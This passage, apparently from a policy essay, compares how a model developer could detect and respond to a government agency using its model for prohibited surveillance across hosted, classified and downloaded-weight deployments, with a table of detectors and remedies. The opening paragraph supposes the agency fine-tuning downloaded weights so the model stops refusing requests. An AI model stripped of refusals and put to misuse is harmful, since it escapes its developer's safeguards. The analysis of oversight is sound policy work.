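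**Downloaded weights.** The agency copies the model onto its own computers and trains it to stop refusing requests. It keeps a log only if it chooses to. The licence may not forbid the project, since Meta now allows American security agencies to use Llama for military work. If the licence does forbid it and someone tells the developer, the developer can sue, with a better chance against an American agency than Meta had against a Chinese military institute. The agency will still have the model, though, and can switch to another.

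| Deployment | Who could detect the breach | What the developer could do | What others could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or its cloud partner, and agency staff | Block requests, suspend the account, end the contract | Congress or an inspector general could demand the logs |
| Classified deployment | Agency staff and government inspectors | Ask questions, withhold new versions, sue | Inspectors could read the logs; staff could report the breach |
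| Downloaded weights | Agency staff, and inspectors if records exist | Sue under the licence, if it forbids the use | Staff could report the breach; courts could act if a law forbade it |

The developer can do less in each row than in the one above, but an employee of the agency could expose the project in all three. That employee would be in a much stronger position if a statute banned the surveillance. Without such a law, she would be reporting that her agency had broken a supplier's terms of service, and her superiors could truthfully reply that nobody had done anything illegal.
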